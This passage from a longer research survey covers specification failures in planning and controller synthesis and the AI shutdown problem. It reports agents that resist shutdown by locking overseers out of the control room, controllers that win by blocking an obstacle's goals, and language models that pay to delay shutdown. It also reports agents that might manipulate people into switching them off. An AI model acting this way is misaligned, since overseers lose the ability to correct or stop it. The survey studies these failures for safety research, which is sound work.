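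A designer who foresaw the problem could write a temporal formula forbidding a third splash, but Srivastava and colleagues assume that people notice the problem only later. In their method, people label complete histories as having no, mild or severe side effects. A learning algorithm uses these examples to build a controller that predicts the label. The controller works like a tracking automaton, except that its transitions can be random. The planner then adds the controller's state to the state of the world. It looks for the best behaviour that respects a limit on how often each kind of side effect may happen and a limit, called "slack", on how much worse the agent may do at its original task.

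In one experiment, an agent has to push a box across a room with a rug. Dirtying more than 25% of the rug is a severe side effect, and dirtying 1% to 25% is mild. The agent can avoid both by wrapping the box, but wrapping carries a penalty. A controller with eight nodes, learned from 75 labelled histories, classified 91.4% of new histories correctly. When the agent ignored side effects, it caused severe damage in 95% of simulated runs. With the controller and a slack of 20%, it caused no severe damage, but with a slack of 15%, the planner found no solution.

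An earlier method failed even with perfect information about the side effects, partly because it spread the slack evenly over all states. In a small box problem with a total slack of 5 and a discount factor of 0.99, it allowed a slack of only (1 − 0.99) × 5 = 0.05 in each state. Wrapping the box requires a slack of 5, so the agent could never do it.

The box experiment is a weak test of memory because the tolerance for both mild and severe damage was zero. The agent had to keep the rug almost perfectly clean, so it hardly needed to remember how much was already dirty. The car experiment is a better test. Driving fast through puddles counted as a mild side effect only if it made up more than 25% of the route, and as a severe one if pedestrians were nearby. The controller eliminated both kinds with a slack of 15%. However, no finite machine can track a percentage exactly over arbitrarily long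 routes, so a controller can only approximate such a rule. The method also depends on people to label the histories and choose the slack.

### What others come to believe

If a robot puts the dishes away in a different cupboard, nothing is broken, but the next person will look for them in the wrong place. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) use that term for changes in what others know or believe that the objective did not specify. These include false beliefs, as with the dishes, and ignorance, as when somebody changes your password without telling you the new one. True beliefs can also do harm. In one example, a virtual assistant correctly tells Bob the mall is open during a pandemic, and he goes and gets infected.

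The researchers tested a kitchen robot that learns from rewards. When it finishes cooking, it gets an extra reward based on how well a person can expect to do in the kitchen afterwards, given what that person has seen. They compared it with a robot that ignored the person and one that assumed the person could see everything. The table gives the additional penalty for the person in each case.

| Situation | Robot considers what the person has seen | Robot ignores the person | Robot assumes the person sees everything |
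|---|---|---|---|
| Person needs the dishes | 0 | −7 | 0 |
| Person needs the utensils | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Person needs the dishes but checks only one cupboard | 0 | cannot finish | 0 |
| Warning sign on a wet floor is in the robot's way | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Open cupboard would reveal expired food | 0 | −8 | −8 |

When the robot assumed that the person could see everything, it knocked over the warning sign, because somebody who could see the wet floor would not need it. Walking around the sign would have lowered the robot's score by only 2. The researchers wrote the person's possible policies by hand, whereas a real robot would have to learn them. Their method also penalises a false belief only if it makes the person do worse, so it does not discourage harmless deception.

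Klassen, Muise and McIlraith return to symbolic planning in *Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences* (2023). They describe the 2022 method as adding a preference against each possible side effect, and they extend it to preferences about beliefs, such as "Alice correctly believes that the cake is gone". In a problem with eight agents who each had a secret, a plan that only reached the goal took 7 actions. When the planner also tried to give everyone as many correct beliefs as possible, it found a 32-action plan that achieved 60 of the 64 possible correct beliefs.

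That plan would be bad for agents who wanted to keep their secrets. The researchers also gave the planner preferences for false beliefs, and it found a plan that left the agents with 52 of a possible 64 false beliefs. The method can make a planner take beliefs into account, but the designer still has to decide which beliefs the planner should protect or change.

### Models learned from data

A person who builds a planning model by hand usually writes the goal too, and includes only the facts that matter for the task. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022) argue that omissions will become more common if programs learn these models from data. Users who did not build the model may not know which fluents it contains, or may misunderstand them, for example by not knowing how small an object must be to count as "small". They may also never have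 thought through how a moving robot could break a vase, which somebody building the model by hand might have to do. People without training may expect the planner to use common sense.

But learned models could also make omissions easier to detect. A general-purpose model may have a fluent for whether the vase is broken, even if the user never thought of it. The planner can then detect the change and try to avoid it. This works only if the learning program learns effects that are irrelevant to the immediate task. If the vocabulary can't describe a broken vase, a plan that breaks it scores the same as one that doesn't. The planner will also fail to detect the damage if the model has the fluent but wrongly predicts that the vase will survive.

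A larger vocabulary also has drawbacks, because it adds harmless changes to the fluent count, and these can outweigh a harmful one. Planning can also slow down quickly, as the storage problems with duplicate objects show. Klassen and colleagues call for faster algorithms and for benchmarks with incomplete goals, because the standard competition problems assume the goal includes everything the user wants.

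Researchers have since built such a benchmark for language-model agents, which take instructions in ordinary language. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models with four sets of supporting software on 48 computer tasks. With full instructions, the agents completed the task in 77.0% of runs and obeyed its restrictions in 98.7%. When the researchers left the restrictions out of the instructions, the agents completed the task in 77.5% of runs but complied with the restrictions in only 4.7%, and no run did both.

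The missing rules were often specific to the task, such as a ban on opening a particular file, and the graders applied them anyway, so this does not show that the agents lacked common sense. Vague restrictions still helped, with compliance at 46.6%. The agents could have asked about missing restrictions but seldom did. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to the questions they did ask would have raised compliance only from 4.7% to 9.4%.

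## Conditional goals met by making the condition false

A rule can fail even if the designer left nothing out of it. "If A then B" is true of every history without A, so an agent that can prevent A doesn't need to achieve B, and preventing A may be much easier. This is called vacuous satisfaction, and it is also why Claire's conditional preference got a perfect weight whenever its condition was false.

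Conditional rules are common in robotics. Tumova and colleagues include "always (if request then eventually response)" in their short list of useful formula patterns. The robot often has some control over whether people make requests, since they must first find it and get its attention.

### The complaints desk

Suppose a service robot runs the complaints desk in a town hall. Its designer wants "if somebody files a complaint, answer it", and writes a preference for each possible complaint c: "always (if filed(c) then eventually answered(c))". Each violation adds 10 to the penalty, and each answer adds 1 for the robot's working time. One day, ten residents come to complain, and the robot has time to answer eight of them.

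| Plan | Complaints filed | Complaints answered | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the desk open all day | 10 | 8 | 2 × 10 + 8 = 28 |
| Close the desk after the eighth complaint | 8 | 8 | 0 + 8 = 8 |
| Close the desk before anyone arrives | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The planner closes the desk before anyone arrives. A faster robot that could answer all ten complaints would do the same, because ten answers would add a penalty of 10. Without the penalty for working time, answering everyone would tie with closing the desk, but a planner that breaks ties by choosing the shorter plan would still close it. If an answer might get lost, closing the desk is the only plan that is certain to satisfy the rule.

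The designer could add a hard constraint that the desk must stay open, but the robot might then hide the complaint forms. A general ban on reducing the number of complaints would also forbid actions the designer wants. For example, if most residents come to complain about a broken lift, a robot that has the lift repaired early in the morning prevents their complaints. The formula is true whether the robot removes the cause of the complaints or the means of making them.

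### Testing whether the rule mattered

In model checking, a program tests whether every history a system can produce satisfies a formula. A system can pass vacuously, which may hide a mistake in the system or the formula. According to *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010), Beatty and Bryant first formally defined this problem in 1994, for formulas of the form "always (if p then q)" in systems where p never happens. Beer and others extended the definition to other temporal formulas in 1997. Under their definition, a formula is vacuous in one of its parts if replacing that part with any other formula never changes the result.

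For the complaints rule, it is enough to replace "eventually answered(c)" with "false", which nothing can satisfy. The rule then becomes "always (if filed(c) then false)", meaning that nobody ever files complaint c. If this stricter formula is also true, the original would have been true with anything in place of "eventually answered(c)", so it made no difference whether the robot answered.

In *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (2003), Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi check whether every part of a formula affects the result. They also generate "interesting witnesses", histories that satisfy the formula non-vacuously. For the town hall, one would be a history in which somebody files a complaint and gets an answer. If the robot's program can produce no such history, the designer knows the rule has never had any effect.

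The test would expose a robot that never opens the desk, but a robot that does little more could pass. If the designer writes one formula covering all complaints, the robot can pass by answering the first resident and then closing the desk for the day. If the designer writes a separate formula for each possible complaint, the test flags the complaints of residents the robot turned away, but also every complaint that nobody wanted to make.

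*Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* says that the replacement test gives debatable results for too many formulas, and that its results can depend on the syntax of the logic and on irrelevant details of the model. For example, adding an unrelated fluent to the model makes more replacements possible, and one of them may change the result.

*A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* applies such tests to formulas without any system, to measure the quality of the formulas themselves. This would not help with the complaints rule, because the second half of the rule matters in systems where people do file complaints, and the fault appears only when a robot can close the desk.

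### Controllers that break their own assumptions

In reactive synthesis, a program builds a controller that makes a formula true whatever the environment does. Few useful guarantees can be met in every environment, so designers usually write the formula as "if the environment behaves as assumed, the system meets its guarantees". Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a coach who promises to win a match if none of the team's players gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning, or by injuring one of those players in the last few minutes.

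In one example, a system receives requests and should grant each one at the next step. The designer assumes that the environment will keep making requests forever but will never make a new one while an old one is waiting. The formula requires the grants only if both assumptions hold. If the system never grants anything, the environment has to break one of the assumptions after its first request, either by making no more requests or by making another while the first is still waiting. The formula is then true, although the system has done nothing.

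Synthesis from LTL formulas in general takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, so designers often use a restricted form called GR(1), short for "generalised reactivity of rank 1". The controllers run indefinitely, so the formulas describe infinite histories, in which "always eventually φ" means that φ is true infinitely often. The central part of a GR(1) formula is:

if (always eventually a₁) and … and (always eventually aₘ), then (always eventually g₁) and … and (always eventually gₙ).

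Here a₁ to aₘ are things the designer assumes will keep happening, and g₁ to gₙ are things the system must keep achieving. Both sides may also include safety rules about what must never happen. A computer can build a controller in time that grows with the square of the number of states.

GR(1) tools require the system to obey its safety rules for at least as long as the environment obeys its own. This prevents the trick with the requests when each request must be granted at the next step, because missing one immediately breaks a safety rule. But Bloem and colleagues show that the trick still works if the system only has to grant each request eventually. However long a request has been waiting, the system could still grant it later, so it never breaks a safety rule before the environment does.

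### A robot in a maze

*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) demonstrates the problem with a robot and a moving obstacle in a maze with two rows of three cells. Walls separate the rows on the left and right, so the only way between them is through the middle.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper row | robot's goal | free | obstacle's goal |
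| Lower row | obstacle's goal, where it starts | free | robot's goal, where it starts |

In each round, the obstacle may move one cell and then the robot may move one cell, but neither can enter an occupied cell. The robot must visit both of its goals infinitely often. The obstacle could make this impossible by staying in the middle forever, so the designer assumes that the obstacle will visit both of its own goals infinitely often.

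The designer wants the robot and the obstacle to take turns. The robot should wait for the obstacle to reach the upper row, move to the lower middle cell, and wait again until the obstacle has reached its goal in the upper right. The robot can then go up and across to its goal in the upper left, and they can return in the same way.

A synthesis tool called slugs built a different controller. If the obstacle doesn't move at once, the robot goes to the lower middle cell and stays there forever, which traps the obstacle in the lower left. If the obstacle gets to the upper row first, the robot permanently occupies the lower left, which is one of the obstacle's goals. In both cases, the robot never reaches its own goal in the upper left, but the formula is still true because the obstacle cannot do what the designer assumed it would do.

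Majumdar and colleagues wrote a new algorithm that prevents such strategies and compared it with the standard one on five mazes. In every maze, the standard algorithm produced a controller that blocked the obstacle.

| Maze (columns × rows) | Standard algorithm: states in controller | Standard algorithm: time | New algorithm: states in controller | New algorithm: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 | under 1 s | 46 | under 1 s |
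| 3 × 10 | 34 | under 1 s | 1,401 | 8 s |
| 3 × 20 | 64 | 21 s | 5,799 | 201 s |
| 25 × 2 | 94 | under 1 s | 2,144 | 4 s |
| 63 × 2 | 397 | under 1 s | 14,259 | 32 s |

The standard controllers are small because a robot that stays parked has little to keep track of. The researchers also tried an obstacle that could move two cells at a time and jump over the robot, so the robot could no longer make the assumptions false. In the maze with 20 rows, the standard controller then had 3,926 states and the new one had 6,000. Most of the size difference in the original maze therefore came from the states needed to reach the goals.

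All five mazes are variations on one design, so the results do not show how often the problem occurs in practice. The researchers also ran three benchmark problems that came with slugs, but these had no assumptions about what the environment would keep doing, so a controller had none to block.

### Keeping the assumption achievable

The new algorithm still requires the original formula to be true, and it adds a requirement that Majumdar and colleagues call non-conflictingness. After every finite history that the controller can produce, the environment must still have some way to meet its assumptions.

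As with the jammed exit in the patrol example, this requirement is about what could have happened, so rewording the maze formula in LTL would not add it, and the synthesis algorithm has to change instead.

The standard algorithm collects the states from which the robot can win. These include states in which the robot can keep the obstacle away from a goal forever, and the algorithm may rank them the same as states on the way to the robot's own goal. The new algorithm includes a state where the robot is blocking the obstacle only if some sequence of moves by both would still take the robot closer to its own goal.

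This would not protect the obstacle if the robot could keep reaching its own goals while the obstacle never reached one of its goals. In that case, the researchers add the obstacle's goal to the robot's list of goals. This doesn't change the formula's meaning, because "if A then G" and "if A then both A and G" are true of the same histories. In the most common implementation, which handles whole sets of states at once, the worst-case time still grows with the square of the number of states.

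The requirement only keeps it possible for the assumption to come true. Majumdar and colleagues point out that an obstacle might need to return to the lower left to recharge before it can go to the upper right. A robot waiting in the lower middle cell would block its way, although the algorithm counts the upper right as reachable. Similarly, the town hall robot could meet the requirement by opening its desk for one minute at dawn every day, because somebody could still file a complaint. Majumdar and colleagues leave two problems to future work: extending the method to LTL in general, and finding the least harmful controller when every successful one has to block the environment.

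Assume-guarantee synthesis, an older method in Bloem and colleagues' survey, builds two components at once. Each must meet its specification when they run together, and must still meet it if the other is replaced with any version that meets its own specification. This rules out sabotage, but it can also rule out reasonable solutions. In one of the survey's examples, the first component must keep sending signals but never at two steps in a row. The second must repeat each signal one step later, and must never go two steps without a signal. Both would meet their specifications if the first component signalled at every other step. But a first component that signalled less often would also meet its specification, and the second could not then meet its own, so the method finds no solution.

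### Conditions the agent cannot influence

The designer could avoid the problem by using only conditions that the agent cannot influence. Bloem and colleagues describe a test for this, called assumption compatibility, which checks whether the environment can make the assumption true whatever the system does. If it can, no controller can win by making the assumption false. They consider this requirement rather strong, and the maze does not meet it because the robot can always sit on one of the obstacle's goals.

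*Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) avoids the problem through its definition of an environment assumption. It also shows that planning under such an assumption differs from planning for the formula "if assumption then goal". An agent planning for the formula must prepare for every environment behavior that meets the assumption against its chosen strategy, including behaviors that would break the assumption if the agent acted differently. The paper describes this as too pessimistic, because the environment does not know which strategy the agent has chosen. The formula is still useful as a step in computing a plan under the assumption.

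De Giacomo, Kampik and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management*, study agents, typically based on language models, that share the work of a business process. The environment must follow the rules of the process whatever the agents do, so no agent can succeed by forcing a violation of them. An agent may also make assumptions about the other agents' strategies. A strategy specifies what an agent would do after any history, so another agent's actions cannot make such an assumption false.

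One example is a process for travel expenses. A traveller submits a claim and marks it as customer-facing or internal. Customer-facing claims go to an expense handler, and internal ones go to a manager. The handler's goal is conditional. If a well-documented claim comes up for assessment, it should eventually get approval, and if the documentation is poor, the traveller should eventually get a refusal or have to resubmit. The handler meets this goal vacuously if every claim goes to the manager.

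In this process, only the traveller decides where a claim goes, so the handler cannot avoid its work in that way. But if the organisation later let the handler forward claims before assessing them, the handler could send them all to the manager and meet its goal perfectly. The designer therefore has to check the goal again whenever an agent gains a new power, even though the formula is the same.

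At the town hall, the designer could make the rule depend on whether residents have a grievance at the start of the day, instead of on whether they file a complaint. Closing the desk before anyone arrives would then incur a penalty of 100 for ten unanswered grievances, compared with 28 for staying open all day. But a condition that the agent cannot influence may also be one that it cannot observe, and the robot has no way to detect a grievance until somebody reports it.

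### Rewarding the condition

Another fix is to make the condition part of the goal, so that a history in which the condition never comes true no longer gets the best score. Bloem and colleagues give example values for a system that should cooperate with its environment, though only the order of the values matters.

| Assumption | Guarantee | Value under "if assumption then guarantee" | Value for a cooperative system |
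|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 1 | 1 |
| false | true | 1 | 0.75 |
| true | false | 0 | 0.25 |
| false | false | 1 | 0 |

The original formula gives a perfect score to a robot that blocks the obstacle and never reaches its own goal, whereas the cooperative values rank this outcome last. The cooperative values also give a system a reason to keep working if an assumption fails through no fault of its own. In another of Bloem and colleagues' examples, a flight control system has to serve all arriving planes on the assumption that no more than 99 arrive at once. Under the original formula, it could stop serving planes altogether as soon as too many arrived. The survey's aims for a system include continuing to try in such cases, being correct and cooperating, but none of the 11 approaches it compares achieves all of its aims.

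Cooperative values make sense in the maze because the designer wants the obstacle to reach its goals, but the town hall's designer does not want residents to have complaints. If the assumption is "somebody files a complaint" and the guarantee is "the robot answers it", an unanswered complaint has a value of 0.25 and no complaint has a value of 0, so the robot would do better by causing a complaint and ignoring it than if there were no complaint.

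Rewarding only answered complaints does not solve this problem. Suppose each answer subtracts 3 from the total penalty. On the day with ten residents, closing the desk before anyone arrives still scores 0, but closing it after the eighth complaint scores 8 − 24 = −16, which is better. On a day when nobody has a complaint, the robot can get the same −16 by switching off the lift and answering the first eight people who complain about it. Likewise, a robot rewarded for obeying its shutdown button has a reason to make somebody press it.

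## Writing a shutdown instruction as a preference between histories

One way to write a shutdown instruction as a temporal formula is "always (if pressed then next off)", which requires the agent to be off at the instant after somebody presses the button. The formula does not specify whether the agent should care if anybody presses the button. An agent that stops anyone from reaching the button therefore satisfies the formula vacuously, because the button is never pressed.

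Suppose a warehouse robot gets 1 point for each parcel it sorts. It has sorted 3 of the day's 10 parcels when its supervisor sets off for the control room, where the button is. If the formula is a hard constraint, the robot will end the day with 3 points if she presses the button and 10 if she doesn't. If it can lock the control room in the time it takes to sort one parcel, it can finish with 9 points and still satisfy the formula.

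The designer might add a bonus for shutting down on request.

| Bonus | Points if she presses | Points if she doesn't | The robot has a reason to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | prevent the press |
| 5 | 8 | 10 | prevent the press |
| 7 | 10 | 10 | do neither |
| 9 | 12 | 10 | cause the press |

Only a bonus of exactly 7 removes both incentives, and it does so only on that day. On a day with 12 parcels to sort, the robot would get 12 points without a press and 10 with one, so it would lock the door again.

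### The problem in *Corrigibility*

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gave this problem its standard form. They call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though rational agents have incentives by default to resist. They look for a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, under which an agent shuts down when somebody presses a button but has no incentive to prevent or cause the press. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists their broader requirements. The agent should tolerate or help attempts to alter it or turn it off, not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve the programmers' control as the system changes. The formula about the button covers only part of the first requirement.

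Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, proposed a correction that varies by case so that the agent always expects the same total whether it shuts down or keeps running. The warehouse robot's bonus would be 7 on the day with 10 parcels and 9 on the day with 12. This method, called utility indifference, removes the robot's reason to lock the door. But a robot that is indifferent to whether its shutdown button is pressed also has no reason to spend a minute repairing the button, if people use it only for shutdown. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists wanting to preserve the switch as a separate requirement.

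Other researchers have made shutdown attractive to the agent. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an earlier model in which every state has a negative reward except shutdown, which has a reward of zero, so the best policy is to go to the shutdown state. In *Shutdown seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose giving an agent shutdown as its final goal and having it do useful work in order to be shut down. They see a safety benefit, since an agent that learned to escape human control would then switch itself off. Soares and colleagues had objected that such an agent might manipulate people into switching it off, but Goldstein and Robinson consider this less serious than it looks.

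The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general result in 2024, which Thorstad sets out. An agent can lower the probability of a press by acting to prevent it, raise the probability by pressing the button itself, or leave the button alone. If the agent prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one, it will act to prevent the press. If it has the opposite preference, it will press the button. The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive and that it cares about tampering with the button only because of the effects.

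An agent with no preference between the two outcomes would leave the button alone. But if the agent has a complete ranking, as in the warehouse, such ties are rare and any small change to either outcome breaks them. Thornley proposes dropping the requirement that the ranking be complete.

### Valuing how things unfold

If a warehouse robot's only goal is a final state, such as "all parcels sorted", it ranks two afternoons equally when both end with the parcels sorted, even if the supervisor spent one of them behind a locked door, trying to stop the robot. A ranking over histories can put that afternoon below one in which nobody wanted to stop the robot. Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, similarly argues that an agent may value how things unfold as well as the outcome. People's ability to turn an agent off when they want to is a fact about a course of events, so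 preferences about future states alone express it poorly.

But the problem had been stated in terms of histories from the start. In the discussion of *Consequentialism and corrigibility*, a reader pointed out that *Corrigibility* defines its utility function over an action, an observation and a second action, which together make up the complete history of its three-step scenario. Byrnes replied that he had not read one of the earlier papers the reader cited, but that some researchers did seem to expect powerful agents to care only about long-term outcomes.

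Rohin Shah had argued more generally in 2018 that any behaviour maximises some utility function over histories. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, illustrates this with a creature that just twitches. A function that gives 1 to histories with exactly those twitches and 0 to all others makes the twitching optimal. Another function of the same kind makes locking the control room optimal. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) notes that the standard axioms of rational choice, without further assumptions, permit any ordering of histories. Allowing an agent to have preferences over histories therefore doesn't constrain what it will do, so the designer has to specify which histories it may prefer to which others.

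### Comparing only histories of the same length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes such a restriction, called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A history's length is the number of steps before the agent shuts down. POST has two conditions:

1. The agent has a preference between many pairs of histories of the same length.
2. The agent has no preference between any two histories of different lengths.

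Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers x to y if it would always choose x over y, and has no preference if it would choose between them at random. A planner that always chose the shorter of two unranked histories would therefore violate POST, even if its written ranking was correct.

Only the shutdown signal ends a history in this sense, and all histories in which the signal never arrives count as having the same length. A robot that gets run over and a robot that crosses the road safely can therefore have histories of the same length, so the agent can still prefer the safe crossing and has a reason to look out for cars.

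In one of Thornley's examples, people have failed to give an agent the right values, and it cares only about making paperclips. It can allow its overseers to shut it down, or it can spend resources on resisting them. If it resists, it makes one fewer paperclip at the first step. Each choice can lead to a short history or a long one.

| History | Paperclips at step 1 | Paperclips at step 2 | Length | Total |
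|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow-short | 1 | off | 1 | 1 |
| Allow-long | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Resist-short | 0 | off | 1 | 0 |
| Resist-long | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

An agent that compared totals would rank all four histories, from best to worst, as Allow-long, Resist-long, Allow-short, Resist-short. A POST agent prefers Allow-short to Resist-short and Allow-long to Resist-long, and ranks no other pair. It has no preference between Allow-short and either of the long histories, although it prefers Allow-long to Resist-long. As with the owner of the robot bee, this is a gap in the ranking, not indifference. The agent would still have no preference between Allow-short and Allow-long if Allow-long contained a million more paperclips, so the designer doesn't have to set an exact bonus.

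LPP cannot express such a ranking, but a rulebook can. It can include one rule against long histories and another against short ones, with neither ranked above the other and no other rule ranked above them.

### Why the agent would not pay for more time

Suppose that if the paperclip agent allows shutdown, it gets Allow-short with probability 0.9 and Allow-long with probability 0.1. If it resists, it gets Resist-short with probability 0.1 and Resist-long with probability 0.9. The expected number of paperclips is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 for allowing shutdown and 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for resisting, so an agent that maximised this number would resist.

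POST by itself doesn't settle the matter, because it covers choices between single histories and both options here are gambles. An agent could satisfy POST and still rank gambles by their expected number of paperclips. Thornley needs a further assumption, which he calls "If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts". Suppose option X leads to one of the outcomes X₁ to Xₙ and option Y to one of Y₁ to Yₙ, all with positive probability. The assumption is that the agent prefers X to Y if:

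- it has no preference between any two of X₁ to Xₙ;
- it finds each Xᵢ at least as good as the corresponding Yᵢ;
- it strictly prefers at least one Xᵢ to its Yᵢ.

The probabilities of the outcomes may differ between X and Y, but they don't affect the comparison. Thornley gives the example of a free ice cream whose flavour depends on the spin of a wheel. Someone with no preference between the flavours wouldn't pay the seller a dollar to make pistachio more likely. He also expects training to teach agents not to pay for such changes. For example, if a robot's owner doesn't mind which of two identical coffees it brings, the owner will object if it bribes the barista to get the one on the right.

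Let X be allowing shutdown, with Allow-short and Allow-long as its two outcomes, and let Y be resisting. POST implies that the agent has no preference between Allow-short and Allow-long. Resisting is worse at both lengths, yielding 0 paperclips instead of 1 at length 1 and 2 instead of 3 at length 2. The assumption then implies that the agent prefers to allow shutdown, even though resisting would make the longer history nine times as likely. Thornley uses the name Neutrality for the resulting property that the agent never accepts a loss to shift probability between histories of different lengths.

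In realistic cases, each outcome is a gamble over histories of one length, so the lack of preference has to extend to these gambles. Thornley derives this extension from POST and three conditions that he expects competent agents to meet.

The argument also requires that resisting shutdown leave the agent worse off. Thornley thinks it nearly always will, because time and energy spent on resisting can't go towards making paperclips. But if the best site for a paperclip factory is on top of the shutdown button, the agent will build there and block the button by accident. He proposes having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all.

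Another problem arises if the agent can be certain about lengths. A POST agent offered a straight choice between Allow-short and Resist-long picks at random, so it resists some of the time. Thornley replies that a competent agent never gives any length a probability of zero, because then no evidence could change its mind about that length, and it would accept ruinous bets that the length would not occur. Every real choice would therefore be between gambles that cover the same lengths, as in the example.

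### Long-term plans and reckless ones

Neutrality compares two options only if one of them is at least as good at every length. Many useful choices are not like that. Suppose an agent manages a user's money. It can earn $1 now and nothing later, or nothing now and $3 later if it is still running. The first option is better if shutdown comes early and the second if it comes late. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, from Neutrality and further assumptions about rational choice. If X and Y give positive probability to the same finite set of lengths L, the agent chooses X over Y whenever

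Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l),

where both sums run over every length l in L, and u(X | l) is the expected utility of X if the history has length l. With one unit of utility per dollar, the quick option has 1 + 1 = 2 and the investment has 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. The probabilities of the lengths do not appear in the formula. Such an agent behaves like a person who is certain that nothing they do can change when they will die, but who still has reason to save.

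A person with that belief might also take terrible risks. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can work, which earns $1 and leads to early shutdown with probability 0.01, or steal, which earns $2 and leads to early shutdown with probability 0.99. If the agent is still running afterwards, it earns another $100.

| Option | Total if shutdown is early | Total if shutdown is late | Expected total |
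|---|---|---|---|
| Work | $1 | $101 | 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 101 = $100 |
| Steal | $2 | $102 | 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 102 = $3 |

Stealing earns a dollar more at each length, so the neutral agent steals and gives up $97 in expected earnings. Thornley accepts this as a drawback, but answers that the agent will at least let its owners shut it down, and that they can then retrain it to care about breaking the law. This works only if the owners catch the theft and can tolerate such a harm happening once.

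### Training agents to be neutral

Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, can teach an agent always to prefer the longer history if there is more to gain there. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, used a different reward, called DReST. The agent plays the same small game many times, and the reward shrinks if it keeps choosing the same length. In round i, collecting a coin of value c earns

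λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how often the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available and m is the most it could collect at this length. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long one in both of the first two rounds. In round 3, choosing it again multiplies the reward by 0.9, while switching to the short one multiplies it by 0.9⁻¹, or about 1.11. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it cannot simply alternate. Its best policy is to choose a length at random and then collect as much as it can at that length.

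The first experiments used very simple agents, each of which learned a single grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones. In their example grid, the agent shuts down after two steps, which is enough to reach a coin worth 2. If it steps on a button, it gets a third step and can reach a coin worth 4.

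The neutrality score is −Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l), where Pr(l) is the probability that the agent chooses length l. It is 0 if the agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses each of two lengths half the time. Usefulness is the share of the coins available at the chosen length that the agent collects. In the example, an agent with perfect scores presses the button half the time, and takes the 4 if it has pressed the button and the 2 if it has not.

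On the new grids, DReST agents trained with PPO and A2C, two standard learning algorithms, scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality. They were also 11% and 18% more useful than agents trained with ordinary rewards, although the ordinary agents did better on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from overfitting, that is, from fitting the training examples too closely.

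The updated version of *Towards shutdownable agents* also covers two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers trained each on 2,048 written problems with four options: the best and worst short histories and the best and worst long ones. They then tested the models on 500 problems about other kinds of task. A second test, also of 500 problems, was closer to actual resistance. The model could accept a lower score at each history length to make late shutdown more likely, which raised its expected score, as in the paperclip example.

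| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing a long history | 0.995 | 0.487 | 0.789 | 0.502 |
| Probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.620 | 0.297 | 0.418 | 0.227 |
| Share of problems where paying was the likeliest choice | 0.594 | 0.006 | 0.530 | 0.000 |

The models had trained only on choices between definite histories, so the improvement on gambles is evidence for the step from POST to Neutrality. An increase in randomness alone would have moved both models towards 0.5. But Neutrality requires that the agent never accept a lower score to influence shutdown, and a model that sampled its answers would still do so in roughly a quarter of cases. Llama also learned something cruder than Neutrality, becoming reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so improved its score at every length.

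These were multiple-choice questions about shutdown, and the researchers plan to test language models on longer computer tasks. In an earlier experiment with a smaller Llama model, the influence was described as acting on a human overseer. Training reduced how often the model chose it from 91% to 47%.

### Money pumps

Agents with gaps in their preferences can trade themselves into a worse position. Suppose the paperclip agent can have Allow-long, with 3 paperclips. It has no preference between that and Allow-short, so it may swap. It also has no preference between Allow-short and Resist-long, with 2 paperclips, so it may swap again. It then has one fewer paperclip than it could have had in a history of the same length. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. The objection is that a capable agent would notice the danger and fill the gaps, and a complete ranking would bring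 back the incentive to resist or seek shutdown.

Thornley replies that the agent can protect itself by deciding at the start never to end up with something worse than an option it gave up, and sticking to that plan. It can then make the first swap and refuse the second. Some philosophers consider this irrational, because the agent's choice between Allow-short and Resist-long then depends on what it turned down earlier. Thornley answers that an engineer only needs to know whether an agent can behave this way, and it clearly can. Designers would still have to train it to do so, and each of the multiple-choice tests involved only one decision.

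His framework allows another reply to the money pump. Under Neutrality+, the agent has a complete ranking of all gambles that cover the same lengths. If every choice outside training is between such gambles, the agent never faces there the unranked pairs that a money pump requires. The gaps in its ranking would then affect only how it learns to choose.

### Good news, bad news and other agents

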